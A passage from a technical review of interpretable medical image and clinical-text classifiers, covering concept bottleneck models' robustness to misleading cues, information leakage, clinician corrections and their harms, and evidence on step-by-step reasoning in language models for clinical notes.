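The team then built ten two-class tasks with deliberately misleading cues. In the training data, positive cases come from one group and negative cases from another, such as different hospitals, sexes or age groups. The test data reverse this pairing, so a classifier that has learned to recognise the hospital will get nearly everything wrong. The table shows average accuracy in percent when the cue still holds, when it is reversed, and on ten ordinary datasets.

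| Model | X-ray: cue holds | X-ray: cue reversed | X-ray: ordinary | Skin: cue holds | Skin: cue reversed | Skin: ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, whole network trained | 96.7 | 17.0 | 70.2 | 95.6 | 47.6 | 84.3 |
| Direct, only last layer trained | 95.2 | 30.7 | 73.8 | 91.9 | 52.1 | 82.8 |
| Direct, also trained on the finding data | 86.9 | 55.1 | 67.0 | 88.9 | 59.1 | 77.2 |
| Findings plus a direct channel | 95.2 | 30.6 | 74.7 | 92.2 | 52.0 | 81.7 |
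| KnoBo | 89.7 | 58.8 | 73.1 | 86.0 | 70.5 | 78.1 |

When the cue was reversed, KnoBo beat the fully trained direct network by 41.8 points on X-rays and 22.9 on skin. A direct network that had also learned from the finding data (third row) beat the same baseline by 38.1 points on X-rays and 11.5 on skin, so about nine-tenths of KnoBo's gain on X-rays and half of its gain on skin came from the annotations. The concept stage made a clearer difference on ordinary X-rays, where KnoBo beat this second network by 6.1 points. The stage therefore helped, but much less than the comparison with the fully trained direct network suggests.

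KnoBo's robustness also has limits. Its score of 58.8% on X-rays is still poor, since guessing would score 50% on the reversed tasks. KnoBo scored 38.8% and 45.3% on the tasks built around age and the patient's position during the X-ray, so its scores for clinical findings still reflected the misleading cues.

Several features of the design help exclude such cues. The detectors were trained on separate images without the artificial pairing, and the list has no entry for the hospital or the patient's sex. Only the final weights were trained on the misleading data, and the expected signs limited how far these weights could adapt to it. When Koh and colleagues changed the backgrounds of bird photographs between training and testing, the joint concept model's error was 48%, compared with 63% for the direct model. They explain that a trait such as wing colour occurs in many species, and so against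 many backgrounds, which weakens its link with any one background. The same should apply to a clinical finding that occurs in several diseases.

The model in the fourth row of the table supports this account. It used KnoBo's list but added a direct channel from the image, and it did no better on reversed cues than a direct classifier. It also scored the findings by a cruder method, so the channel may not be the only cause of that result. When Yang and colleagues replaced KnoBo's trained detectors with a similar method, its overall average across the misleading and ordinary datasets fell from 73.7% to 69.9% on X-rays and from 78.2% to 73.4% on skin images.

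The medical texts mattered less than the paper's title implies. A list that GPT-4 wrote without looking anything up gave overall averages of 72.9% and 77.7%, within one percentage point of the PubMed list. On X-rays, the textbook list scored slightly lower than the GPT-4 list, at 72.4%. The gains came mainly from having detectors for sensible findings, regardless of the list's source.

### Concepts that language models propose or label

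A language model can write a plausible list of findings that includes some an image can't show. Two medical students rated samples of Yang and colleagues' concepts at 3.7 to 3.9 out of 4 for relevance, but only 2.7 to 3.3 for whether someone could verify them from the image. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) found worse problems in the concepts generated for a set of skin-lesion photographs. Those concepts included "warm to the touch", which a photograph can't show, and "medical report", which isn't a property of the lesion.

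A model can have this problem and still be highly accurate. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) explains why for one popular type of model. These models compute concept scores as a linear function of image features z, using a matrix W_c, and then compute the label as a linear function of the scores, using a matrix W_f. The output is W_f W_c z, and because the product of two matrices is a single matrix, the whole model is one linear classifier on z. With enough concepts, the label step can combine the scores into nearly any linear classifier, whatever the concepts are called. The team replaced the concepts with random strings of letters, and then with terms from Roman law, and the models still classified over 85% of images correctly on a benchmark of 100 everyday categories.

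This undermines claims that automatically generated concepts make a classifier readable without reducing its accuracy. If nonsense concepts would have given the same accuracy, that accuracy is not evidence that the findings contributed. Tapli and colleagues recommend adding a nonlinear step before the concept scores and testing each model with irrelevant concepts. KnoBo's detectors have a nonlinear step, so the algebra does not apply to it exactly, but a test with nonsense findings would still have been informative.

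*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy concept models lose when their concepts are chosen or labelled automatically. The study used generated pictures of fictional robots whose type depends on known body parts, such as the shape of the feet. A direct network identified the type of 88% of robots. A standard concept model scored 84.5% with the true list of parts and correct training labels. It scored 72% when an image–text model supplied the labels for a list that annotators might plausibly have compiled, and 73% when a language model chose the concepts. More flexible designs recovered most of the loss, reaching 82% to 85%, but they did so by passing unnamed information from the image to the step that predicts the type.

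### When readability costs accuracy

Predicting named findings first lowers accuracy mainly when the list of findings omits something the label depends on, or when the model predicts the listed findings poorly. In the robot experiment, the standard concept model was 3.5 points less accurate than the direct network even with the complete list, because it misidentified some parts. For example, its predictions of whether a robot had knees were no better than chance.

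The team then gave the model a list that omitted some types of feet, as might happen if annotators had seen too few examples, and accuracy dropped to 77.6%. Even when the team supplied the correct value for every listed part, which eliminated detector errors, the model was right for only 77% of the robots with unlisted feet, compared with 92% of the others.

Much of the evidence for a general trade-off comes from one collection of bird photographs. Skirzyński and colleagues found that 72 of the 123 papers they reviewed on concept models used it, while six used the knee data. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a direct network identified 91.9% of the birds correctly, compared with 64% to 76% for existing concept models. The gap was much smaller on a collection of animal photographs, where the direct network scored 89.3% and the concept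 models scored 84% to 88%. On a third collection, a training penalty that discouraged concept scores from carrying excess information raised one concept model from 79.7% to 86.0%, close to the direct network's 86.6%. So part of the usual gap comes from how developers train these models.

Koh and colleagues' bird results show why compared models must be trained with the same annotations. Their joint concept model had an error of 19.9%, which was 2.4 percentage points higher than the 17.5% error of a direct model trained without the trait labels. It was 3.7 points higher than the 16.2% error of the multitask model, which was trained with the same annotations as the concept model.

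In some tasks, the intermediate stage helps a great deal. Skirzyński and colleagues tested models on checking completed Sudoku boards, which are valid only if all 27 rows, columns and blocks are correct. The models could leave difficult boards to a human but had to be 99% accurate on the rest. A standard concept model that checked the 27 rules separately could handle 80% of boards, while a direct network could handle under 3%. Learning the rules one at a time is much easier than learning them all from a single valid-or-invalid label. But the concept model also had 27 additional labels for each training board, which the direct network lacked. Diagnoses that require a patient to meet every criterion on a list might benefit in a similar way.

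The most direct recent comparison for medical images is *Certified, Not Explained* (Parveen and Zia, 2026). Parveen and Zia trained three kinds of image network to predict whether radiologists would consider a lung nodule malignant, using 764 nodules on CT scans from 348 patients. They trained each kind on the same data with and without a concept stage, which first scored six findings, including the nodule's margin, texture and spiculation (spiky edges). They reported the results as AUCs.

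| Image network | Direct | Through six findings | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.908 | 0.845 | 0.063 |
| Vision transformer | 0.876 | 0.873 | 0.004 |
| Mamba (a network that reads the image as a sequence) | 0.869 | 0.843 | 0.026 |

Predicting findings first reduced accuracy only slightly with the vision transformer but much more with the convolutional network. The transformer's loss was small partly because its direct model was weaker. A hospital would compare the best model of each kind, and the best direct classifier scores 0.035 higher than the best concept model. Missing annotations cannot explain this gap, since only the concept models were trained to predict the radiologists' ratings of the findings.

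The list of findings is a more likely cause. It left out calcification, which often helps radiologists recognise a benign nodule, because the dataset records it in categories rather than on a scale. The findings were also hard to predict, and even for the best network, the average correlation between predicted and actual ratings was only 0.51. When Parveen and Zia gave a version of the Mamba model the radiologists' own ratings for all six findings, its AUC rose to about 0.89, still below that of the direct convolutional network. They had fitted the model's label step to predicted ratings, so refitting it to the radiologists' ratings might have narrowed the gap further.

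## Hidden information in finding scores, and what happens when clinicians correct them

Parveen and Zia carried out a concept intervention on all six findings at once by giving their lung-nodule model the radiologists' own ratings, and the AUC rose. But a correction can also make the predicted label less accurate, because a predicted score may hold information beyond the finding it is named for, and the correction removes that information along with the error.

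An invented model with a single finding shows the problem. Its label step computes

probability of disease = 1 / (1 + e^(−40(c − 0.82))),

where c is the score for the finding, from 0 to 1. One patient scores 0.80 and another scores 0.86. Both scores read as "present", but the model gives the first patient a 31% probability of disease and the second 83%.

Doubt about whether the finding is present can't explain the gap of 52 percentage points. Suppose the score c is a well-calibrated probability that the finding is present, and the disease depends only on the finding. The probability of disease is then c·a + (1 − c)·b, where a is the risk with the finding and b is the risk without it. Raising c by 0.06 can change this by at most 6 percentage points. If the model's probabilities are right, the rest must come from leakage, which means the score also carries other information that separates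 0.80 from 0.86, such as the size of the lesion or the make of the scanner.

Now a clinician looks at the first patient's scan and confirms the finding. The software sets c to 1, which raises the probability from 31% to over 99% and reverses the diagnosis, even though the clinician agreed with the finding already on the screen.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a more realistic case, in which a model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy using findings such as tumour grade. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread to other organs, but none of the findings record this. During training, the model can learn to encode signs of spread in the tumour-grade score, because this makes its recommendations more accurate. A pathologist who then corrects the grade also unknowingly changes the hidden estimate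 of spread.

### Scores that predict more than the true findings do

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, looked for leakage in the knee X-ray models of Koh and colleagues. They retrained the models with only one of the ten findings at a time. For comparison, they predicted the grade from that finding's true value, as radiologists had recorded it. The table shows the root-mean-square error of the predicted grade.

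| Grade predicted from | One finding (lowest and highest of ten) | All ten findings |
|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |
| Scores, joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Scores, sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Scores, independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |

With joint training, the score for one finding predicted the grade nearly as well as the scores for ten. For one of the findings, predicting the grade from the true value gave an error of 0.80, while using the predicted score gave an error of 0.44. A score that only estimated the finding could not have done so much better than the true value, so it must also have contained a good deal of extra information about the grade. Sequential training produced scores that matched or slightly beat the true values for every finding, which hints that they contained a little extra information too.

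Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, confirmed that scores can carry hidden information about the label even if the network that produces them is trained without the label. They trained a network to score whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, and used only those two scores to predict whether the digit was odd or even. The images contained no 4s or 5s, so the true answer to both questions was always "no". The label step should therefore have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

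A score reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between 4s and other digits. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so two scores that both mean "not a 4" can still differ in a way that helps identify the digit. Similarly, if bone-spur scores were slightly higher for images from one hospital, they could help identify the hospital.

Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another test by Mahinpei and colleagues, the label depended on three independent yes-or-no concepts, but the model's list had only two. The true values of those two predicted the label with an AUC of 0.875. A jointly trained model with the same two concepts reached 0.999, and each of its scores also predicted the missing third concept with an AUC of about 0.75.

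Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace these problems to how developers train the scores. The training penalty requires each score to contain enough information to recover its finding, but it doesn't prevent the score from containing other information. A score could even encode the whole image and still satisfy the penalty. If the listed findings don't fully determine the label, joint training rewards the network for keeping the extra information.

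One test used generated pictures of objects, with shape as the label and the object's horizontal position left off the concept list. The scores of an ordinary concept model removed 28% of the uncertainty about that position, beyond what the listed concepts explained. The internal activity of a network that predicts the label directly removed 35%, so the concept layer had filtered out little. On bird photographs, both kinds of model removed only 3.8% of the uncertainty about the unlisted traits. Leakage therefore varies greatly between tasks, and developers have to measure it for each one.

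### Measuring the leak

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as the information that the scores give about the label once the true findings are known:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

Here y is the label, c the true findings, ĉ the predicted scores and H the remaining uncertainty. The extra information in the scores is estimated by comparing two classifiers, one that predicts the label from the true findings alone and one that uses both the true findings and the scores. If the scores hold no extra information, the second classifier has no advantage.

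In the invented example, suppose that the finding's score is 0.80 for half the patients who have it and 0.86 for the other half, and that the model's probabilities are right. Knowing only that the finding is present leaves 0.985 bits of uncertainty about the disease. Knowing the score as well leaves 0.773 bits, so the leakage is 0.212 bits, about a fifth of the uncertainty.

Makonnen and colleagues tested the measure on artificial data in which they could set the amount of leakage. The estimates generally rose and fell with the amount set, but they depended on the type of classifier, and a few were negative, which real leakage can't be. Their smallest datasets had 500 cases. Many medical collections with annotated findings are about that size, so a single estimate from such a collection deserves little confidence.

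Parisini and colleagues separately measure how much more each score reveals about the label than the true finding does, and how much more it reveals about the other findings. They report that these measures strongly predict how a model's accuracy changes when someone corrects its findings. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest a simpler check: round every score to yes or no and see whether the predicted label becomes less accurate. If it does, the list of findings may be incomplete. All these methods estimate the amount of extra information but can't identify whether it is, for example, lesion size or the scanner used, which would matter a great deal to a doctor.

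### Correcting the findings on a knee X-ray

Koh and colleagues ran the first correction experiments on concept bottleneck models. Software made the corrections with no clinician involved, replacing predicted findings with the recorded ones and then recomputing the grade. It corrected findings in the same order for every knee, an order the team had chosen using separate data. Correcting two findings reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, a far larger improvement than any training method had achieved.

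Some of that improvement probably comes from the dataset. The true findings nearly determine the grade, as the error of 0.16 in the table shows, and the team had inferred some of the values for spurs and sclerosis from the grade. The recorded values mostly came from one radiologist. Koh and colleagues take the improvement as a hint that a radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, but they say only a study with real readers could establish this.

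How well corrections worked depended on how the model was trained. The independently trained model was slightly worse than the others before any correction but had the lowest error after all ten. Its label step had learned from true findings, which are what corrections supply. In a jointly trained model that gave the findings very little weight, corrections slightly increased the error because the scores no longer lined up with the findings. When the team replaced the small network in the label step with a weighted sum, accuracy before correction stayed about the same, but corrections helped less, for reasons the team couldn't explain.

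In many classifiers, the label step uses raw scores with no upper limit, so no value means "certainly present". The usual workaround is to set a confirmed finding's score to the 95th percentile of the training scores, and a rejected one's to the 5th. If the 95th percentile were 0.90 in the invented example, confirming the finding would raise the first patient's probability to 96% instead of 99%, which is hardly safer.

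The gain from correcting findings on cancer images varies widely. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation*, a 2026 paper, reports that the AUC for the diagnosis rose by 0.139 for lung nodules, 0.034 for calcifications and 0.011 for masses when software corrected every wrong finding and left the right ones unchanged. These gains assume that someone knows exactly which findings are wrong.

### When a correction makes the label worse

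A clinician given a long list of findings will usually check a few and leave the rest. Even without leakage, this partial correction can make the label worse if two errors were cancelling each other out. Suppose the label step counts findings, and a knee has narrowing but no spur. The model misses the narrowing and reports a spur, so the count is 1, which is correct. A radiologist who removes the spur but doesn't notice the narrowing reduces the count to 0.

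Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, studied how often partial corrections do harm. They define the harm of correcting a set of findings S as

η(S) = R_S − R_∅,

where R_S is the average loss after the correction and R_∅ the average loss before it. The loss is a penalty that grows as the model gives the right label a lower probability, so a positive η means that the correction made things worse.

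One study used artificial data and bird photographs, not medical images. Each bird model had 50 traits and a side channel of unnamed information. With ordinary training, correcting all 50 traits raised the average loss by 0.020. In models trained to do well after full correction, it lowered the loss by 0.002. But when the traits were corrected one at a time in 512 random orders, 91.2% of the orders made the model worse at some point than it was with no corrections. Corrections did more harm when the list of traits left out more of what determined the species.

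That percentage overstates the harm because it counts any measurable rise in the loss. The largest rise during correction averaged 0.0054, while similar bird models in a later study had a starting loss of about 0.74. Harm to individual cases can be larger than the average, though. To reduce the harm, Verghese and colleagues added a training penalty that applies whenever one more correction increases the loss. The share of orders with a harmful point fell to 51.4%, the largest rise fell to 0.0004, and accuracy barely changed.

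A month later, Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026) questioned whether less harm means better corrections in *When Lower Harm Misleads*. A model can also reduce harm by responding weakly to every correction, or by starting from a worse prediction, which leaves less room for a correction to make it worse. When they repeated the bird experiment, the models with the new penalty had a higher loss before any correction for all 80 lists of traits. In a version where both models started from the same predictions, the penalty reduced the harm from a first correction to 8.5% of what it was without the penalty, but it also reduced the benefit to 9.3%.

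Their main evidence comes from three collections of breast ultrasound images with six groups of BI-RADS findings, such as shape and margin. They compared a model trained to minimise the average loss over possible corrections with one trained to minimise the worst loss. They applied both models' corrections to the same starting predictions. The table shows how much harm worst-case training avoided and how much benefit it gave up, when the training and test images came from the same collection.

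| Images | Harm avoided | Benefit lost |
|---|---|---|
| Private hospital collection | 0.008 | 0.017 |
| BUSI (public) | 0.020 | 0.039 |
| BUS-BRA (public) | 0.039 | 0.073 |

The benefit lost was about twice the harm avoided, and it was larger in all 21 combinations of training and test images, although these share data and are not independent tests. In one benign case, correcting the shape or margin helped the worst-case model about half as much as it helped the other model, while correcting the calcifications made both models' predictions worse. Choosing between models by lowest harm also meant that two corrections fixed 0.7 to 3.4 fewer wrong diagnoses per 100 cases.

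Lai and colleagues acknowledge limits to this result. Their models scored findings poorly, and on BUS-BRA, always guessing the most common value would have been more accurate for every group of findings. The net loss appeared only where the predicted findings were poor. A separate test on 146 cases found an effect in the same direction, but it could have been due to chance, and one comparison reversed when the team used the other model's starting predictions. All the corrections came from stored annotations, so the study did not account for clinicians' own mistakes or their choice of what to check.

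Software can at least keep a clinician's correction from making the findings contradict each other. *TRACE* (2026) describes a model that assesses how glioblastoma, a brain tumour, responds to treatment. The model calculates some findings from others by fixed rules, so when a clinician corrects a basic measurement, every finding that depends on it changes too.

### The case for keeping some leakage

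Most research on concept models treats leakage as a defect to remove. Espinosa Zarlenga (*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, 2026) argues that removing it is impractical because real lists of findings are almost always incomplete. If the label step sees only the listed concepts and the list has no entry for scales, no amount of training will let the model reliably recognise a reptile. Parveen and Zia's lung-nodule list was similarly incomplete, with no entry for calcification.

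The paper therefore defines "benign leakage" by two conditions. The unnamed part of the model must hold whatever the image reveals about the label beyond the listed concepts. Information about each listed concept must stay in the part that a correction changes, so that no hidden copy counteracts the correction.

To test the idea, Espinosa Zarlenga cut the bird list to 22 traits and compared a model that used only those traits with one that also had 500 unnamed values. Training penalised the second model for wrong labels after all the traits had been corrected. That model identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for the traits-only model, scored the traits almost equally well, and gained more from corrections. For each species, the two models shared an average of 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted inputs, about the same as two separately trained copies of the traits-only model.

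The accuracy gain is too large to dismiss, and a strict model that misclassifies about half the birds is hard to defend. The evidence on weights is less convincing, because hundreds of unnamed values with small weights can add up, and the 26-point gap suggests that they did. A clinician looking at the 22 named traits would see only part of the basis for the label. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts this, but replies that a partial explanation is still useful and that a strict model with an incomplete list of traits can't fully explain the label either.

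Verghese and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, later proved that the two conditions don't guarantee safe corrections. A correction can do arbitrarily large harm even when both conditions hold almost perfectly. The conditions describe where the information is, but not how the label step reacts when someone changes one part and leaves the rest.

*Foundations of Interpretable Models*, a 2025 paper, argues that extra information about the label can be useful if developers control it, but that a score for one finding should never carry information about another. For medicine, the more serious gap in the defence of extra information is that it does not deal with shortcuts. Espinosa Zarlenga calls the worry legitimate but sets it aside as a problem of neural networks in general. But a channel that can carry information about calcification can also carry information about the scanner or hospital.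 When Yang and colleagues supplemented their list of X-ray findings with a direct channel from the image, the model did no better on reversed cues than a direct classifier.

### What the remedies cost

The table compares accuracy with and without each remedy. The studies used different networks, so only the two figures in a row are comparable.

| Remedy | Images | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
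| Yes-or-no scores (joint training) | Birds | 70.8% | 65.0% |
| Yes-or-no scores (joint training) | Animals | 87.6% | 85.3% |
| Weak information penalty | Birds | 77.6% | 78.3% |
| Strong information penalty | Birds | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Strong information penalty | Animals | 91.1% | 88.7% |
| Strong information penalty | Generated objects | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Side channel (22 traits) | Birds | 47.6% | 73.3% |

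The simplest remedy is to round each score to 0 (no) or 1 (yes) before passing it to the label step. Both invented patients would then have a score of 1, and a retrained label step would give both the same probability of disease, 57%. Confirming the finding would no longer change that probability. However, the model could no longer distinguish the two patients, even if their original scores differed because of a real difference in lesion size.

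*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, a 2022 paper, tested rounding on artificial data with useless concepts, and accuracy fell to about 50%, as it should. Galliamov and colleagues found that, with joint training, rounding lowered accuracy by 5.8 points on birds and 2.3 points on animals. With independent training, it did not lower accuracy on birds (64.4% with rounding, 63.9% without), presumably because a label step trained on true values never learns to use the hidden information. Rounding can still let hidden information through, however. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together capture a surprising amount about an image.

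An information penalty keeps the finer scores but discourages them from carrying extra information. Almudévar and colleagues penalize the model for anything in a score that the true finding can't predict. A weak penalty reduced accuracy only slightly on most of their datasets. A strong one removed all the measured leakage on the generated objects, but accuracy collapsed because the listed properties carry little information about an object's shape. They argue that such a drop isn't a real loss, since the missing accuracy never came from the concepts. That is a fair criticism of the list, but a hospital would still have a worse classifier. On a set of everyday photographs, even the strong penalty reduced measured leakage only from 18.5% to 17.6%, and accuracy fell by 3.3 points.

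Galliamov and colleagues penalise the total amount of image information in the scores, and their accuracy in classifying birds rose from 70.8% to 72.7% with joint training. This gain is compatible with the drop in accuracy under a strong penalty, because a mild penalty can remove detail that is irrelevant to the label, while a strong one also removes relevant detail.

A side channel leaves accuracy high and moves the cost to corrections, since the unnamed values normally stay the same when a clinician changes a finding. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, try to reduce that cost by having the model learn how the unnamed values vary with the findings. If a clinician corrects one finding, each unnamed value moves by

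(covariance with the finding's score / variance of that score) × size of the correction.

They report better accuracy than strict models on incomplete lists, with corrections that still work, but only for birds and animals.

How much leakage matters depends on which findings are on the list. For knee grading, ten findings nearly determine the grade, and independent training reduces accuracy only slightly, so there is little reason to accept leakage. For lung nodules, the obvious first step is to add calcification to the list. Mahinpei and colleagues recommend this kind of repair, with experts using signs of leakage to decide which findings to add or refine. It takes more annotation, but a radiologist can see and correct the new finding.

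## Step-by-step reasoning in the classification of clinical text

With chain of thought, a language model that reads clinical notes writes its own intermediate reasoning, without needing a fixed list of findings. It can mention anything in the note and weigh one finding against another before giving a label. The label can also draw on information missing from the written reasoning, because the model still has access to the whole note when it chooses the label.

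Most findings in a clinical note are already in words, so reasoning steps don't have to extract them from pixels as they would with a scan. The steps can help mainly by adding computation, such as working out whether a fever began before or after a new drug was started.

### Asking for steps and training for them

A user can ask almost any language model to think step by step, which changes the prompt but not the model. A developer can also train a model to reason before it answers, typically by rewarding attempts that end in a correct answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model partly this way. These are called reasoning models, and some have a setting that turns the reasoning off.

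Reasoning models complicate comparisons with direct label prediction. When told to give only the answer, an ordinary model answers directly, but a reasoning model may still write pages of reasoning first, in a part of the output that the scoring software ignores.

### Ninety-five models on clinical text

In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) compared direct and step-by-step prompts on 95 language models and 87 tasks in nine languages. The texts came from health records, case reports and online consultations, whereas most earlier studies had used exam questions. The direct prompt asked for the answer in a set format and added "DO NOT GIVE ANY EXPLANATION". The step-by-step prompt asked the model to solve the task in steps and give a detailed analysis before the result. The team scored only the final answer.

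Step-by-step prompting lowered the average score of 82 of the 95 models. GPT-4o fell from 44.2 to 40.7, DeepSeek R1 from 44.2 to 42.1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 44.8 to 43.3. The other 13 models gained between 0.1 and 2.2 points, ten of them less than one point. Four models were also tested with four other wordings of each prompt, and across all five wordings they lost an average of 2.0 to 3.1 points.

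Wu and colleagues average each model's results across different kinds of tasks, so these scores are not percentages of correct diagnoses. They use accuracy for classification and similar tasks. For extracting information from a note, they use F1, which combines the share of extracted items that are right with the share of true items that the model found. For summaries and written answers, they use ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases match a reference text. They give no separate result for classification, so the decline could be larger or smaller for diagnostic labels than for extraction, where a model has to reproduce every item and its attributes in the right format.

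Wu and colleagues also concluded that stronger models lose less. They ranked the models by their score with the direct prompt, split them into five groups and calculated each group's average loss as a percentage of that score. The last column of the table gives the same models' average losses in points.

| Group, by score with the direct prompt | Average loss, relative | Average loss, points |
|---|---|---|
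| Strongest fifth | 5.8% | 2.4 |
| Second | 6.7% | 2.6 |
| Third | 7.2% | 2.4 |
| Fourth | 8.6% | 2.4 |
| Weakest fifth | 9.9% | 1.9 |

The strongest models lost about as many points as the others, and the weakest group lost the fewest. The relative loss rises as the models get weaker mainly because two points are a larger share of a low score than of a high one. The paper also reports a nearly perfect linear relationship (R² = 0.973), but that line was fitted to the five group averages, which hide large differences between models. In the strongest group alone, the relative loss ranged from 0.9% to 16%.

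### Models that were already reasoning

The direct prompt banned explanations but did not switch off built-in reasoning. For DeepSeek R1 and similar models, the study therefore compared reasoning followed by a bare answer with reasoning followed by a second, visible explanation, and neither condition was direct label prediction.

Alibaba's Qwen3 models allow a better comparison because Wu and colleagues ran them with built-in reasoning both on and off. The table gives the average scores for five model sizes. Rounding may shift these scores by 0.1.

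| Qwen3 model | Reasoning off, direct prompt | Reasoning off, step-by-step prompt | Reasoning on, direct prompt | Reasoning on, step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 33.9 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 37.1 |
| 14B | 36.8 | 34.6 | 40.2 | 37.1 |
| 30B-A3B | 36.2 | 36.9 | 40.9 | 39.4 |
| 32B | 39.3 | 32.8 | 41.0 | 34.5 |
| 235B-A22B | 39.2 | 38.0 | 41.6 | 40.1 |

Only the first column of scores shows direct answering. Turning on the built-in reasoning raised those scores by 1.7 to 6.1 points, and three smaller versions gained about 4 to 5 points. Asking for steps lowered the score in four of the five rows when the built-in reasoning was off, and in every row when it was on.

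The same study that showed a loss from asking for steps also provides good evidence that trained reasoning helps. The paper's title fits only the first result. The comparison is sound for models without built-in reasoning, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, and step-by-step prompting lowered their scores by 3.5 and 3.0 points, respectively.

### Where the written steps went wrong

For each of four models, Wu and colleagues sorted the responses into ten equal groups by length of reasoning and compared both prompts on the same cases within each group. The loss from step-by-step prompting grew with length. For GPT-4o, it rose from about 5% in the groups with the shortest reasoning to about 15% in those with the longest. For Me-LLaMA, a medical model, it rose from about 5% to 22%.

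Comparing the same cases under both prompts removes part of the effect of difficulty, but it doesn't prove that length caused the errors. A model may write more because it has found no clear answer. If so, cutting the text short wouldn't help.

The team also measured how closely the reasoning kept to the note. Software extracted the medical concepts in the note, C_x, and in the reasoning, C_r, and the team calculated

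overlap = |C_r ∩ C_x| / |C_r ∪ C_x| and coverage = |C_r ∩ C_x| / |C_x|.

Suppose a note contains the concepts fever, cough, low oxygen and diabetes, and the reasoning contains fever, cough, pneumonia and tuberculosis. Two of the six distinct concepts appear in both, so the overlap is 0.33. The reasoning covers two of the note's four concepts, so the coverage is 0.50.

When either measure was higher, models scored better with both prompts and lost less from writing out steps. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning is more reliable when it stays close to the patient's record. That is plausible, but overlap also falls whenever the model brings up a diagnosis that the note doesn't name, which a good differential diagnosis has to do. Longer reasoning tends to introduce more concepts that aren't in the note, so the length and overlap results may partly reflect the same thing.

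Numbers, units and abbreviations such as "plt" (platelet count) were more common in the reasoning behind wrong answers than in the reasoning behind correct ones. This suggests that models handle measurements and clinical shorthand poorly, and both are common in real notes.

In the part of the study closest to classification, OpenAI's o3 model checked four models' reasoning about diagnosis and the risk of death for errors. It flagged unsupported or false claims in 7.7% of GPT-4o's responses and in 23% to 28% of those from the other three. It also judged 97% of Me-LLaMA's reasoning incomplete. A clinician who checked 200 of the reviews agreed with at least 97% of the flags for each type of error, but this doesn't show how many errors o3 missed. The clinician also noticed models treating conditions from a patient's history as current.

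### Removing the right answer

Some of the evidence for trained reasoning comes from exam questions. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of them. The change removes the answer a model could have picked just by recognising a familiar description, but a model that can rule out the remaining options should still succeed.

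| Model | Type | Original questions | Right option replaced | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Reasoning | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | Reasoning | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Standard | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Standard | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | Standard | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Standard | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

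The reasoning models lost much less accuracy than the standard models. Bedi and colleagues asked all six models to write out steps, so the steps alone can't explain the difference, and the standard models had large losses despite writing them. Training to reason is a likely explanation, but the models also differ in size, training data and developer, and the study did not test the same models answering directly. With only 68 questions, the plausible ranges for o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap.

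*MediQAl* tests models on French medical questions and allows closer comparisons because it covers standard and reasoning models from the same developer. Among open-ended questions, GPT-4o scored 13.7 points lower on those that needed several steps of reasoning than on those that tested understanding. The gap was 8.3 points for o3, OpenAI's reasoning model. For DeepSeek, it was 13.0 points for the standard model and 9.5 for the reasoning model, R1. But the advantage wasn't consistent across all the models tested. On multiple-choice questions with one right answer, the average gap was 2.2 points for reasoning models and 5.5 for standard ones, while on open-ended questions it was 7.3 and 7.8.

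The strongest models now score so high on medical exams that any gain from step-by-step reasoning would be hard to measure. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok-4 scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 questions from Japan's national medical exam. Even a perfect score would be less than five points higher. All four models ran with step-by-step prompting, so the result doesn't show what the steps contributed. Newer models have since replaced all four, and a useful test of them would need harder cases and different levels of reasoning.

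### A staged procedure for difficult cases

Microsoft's MAI-DxO uses an external procedure that sets the model's task at each stage. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case starts with a short description of the patient. The system then asks questions and orders tests, and a second model with access to the full case reveals only what the system requests.

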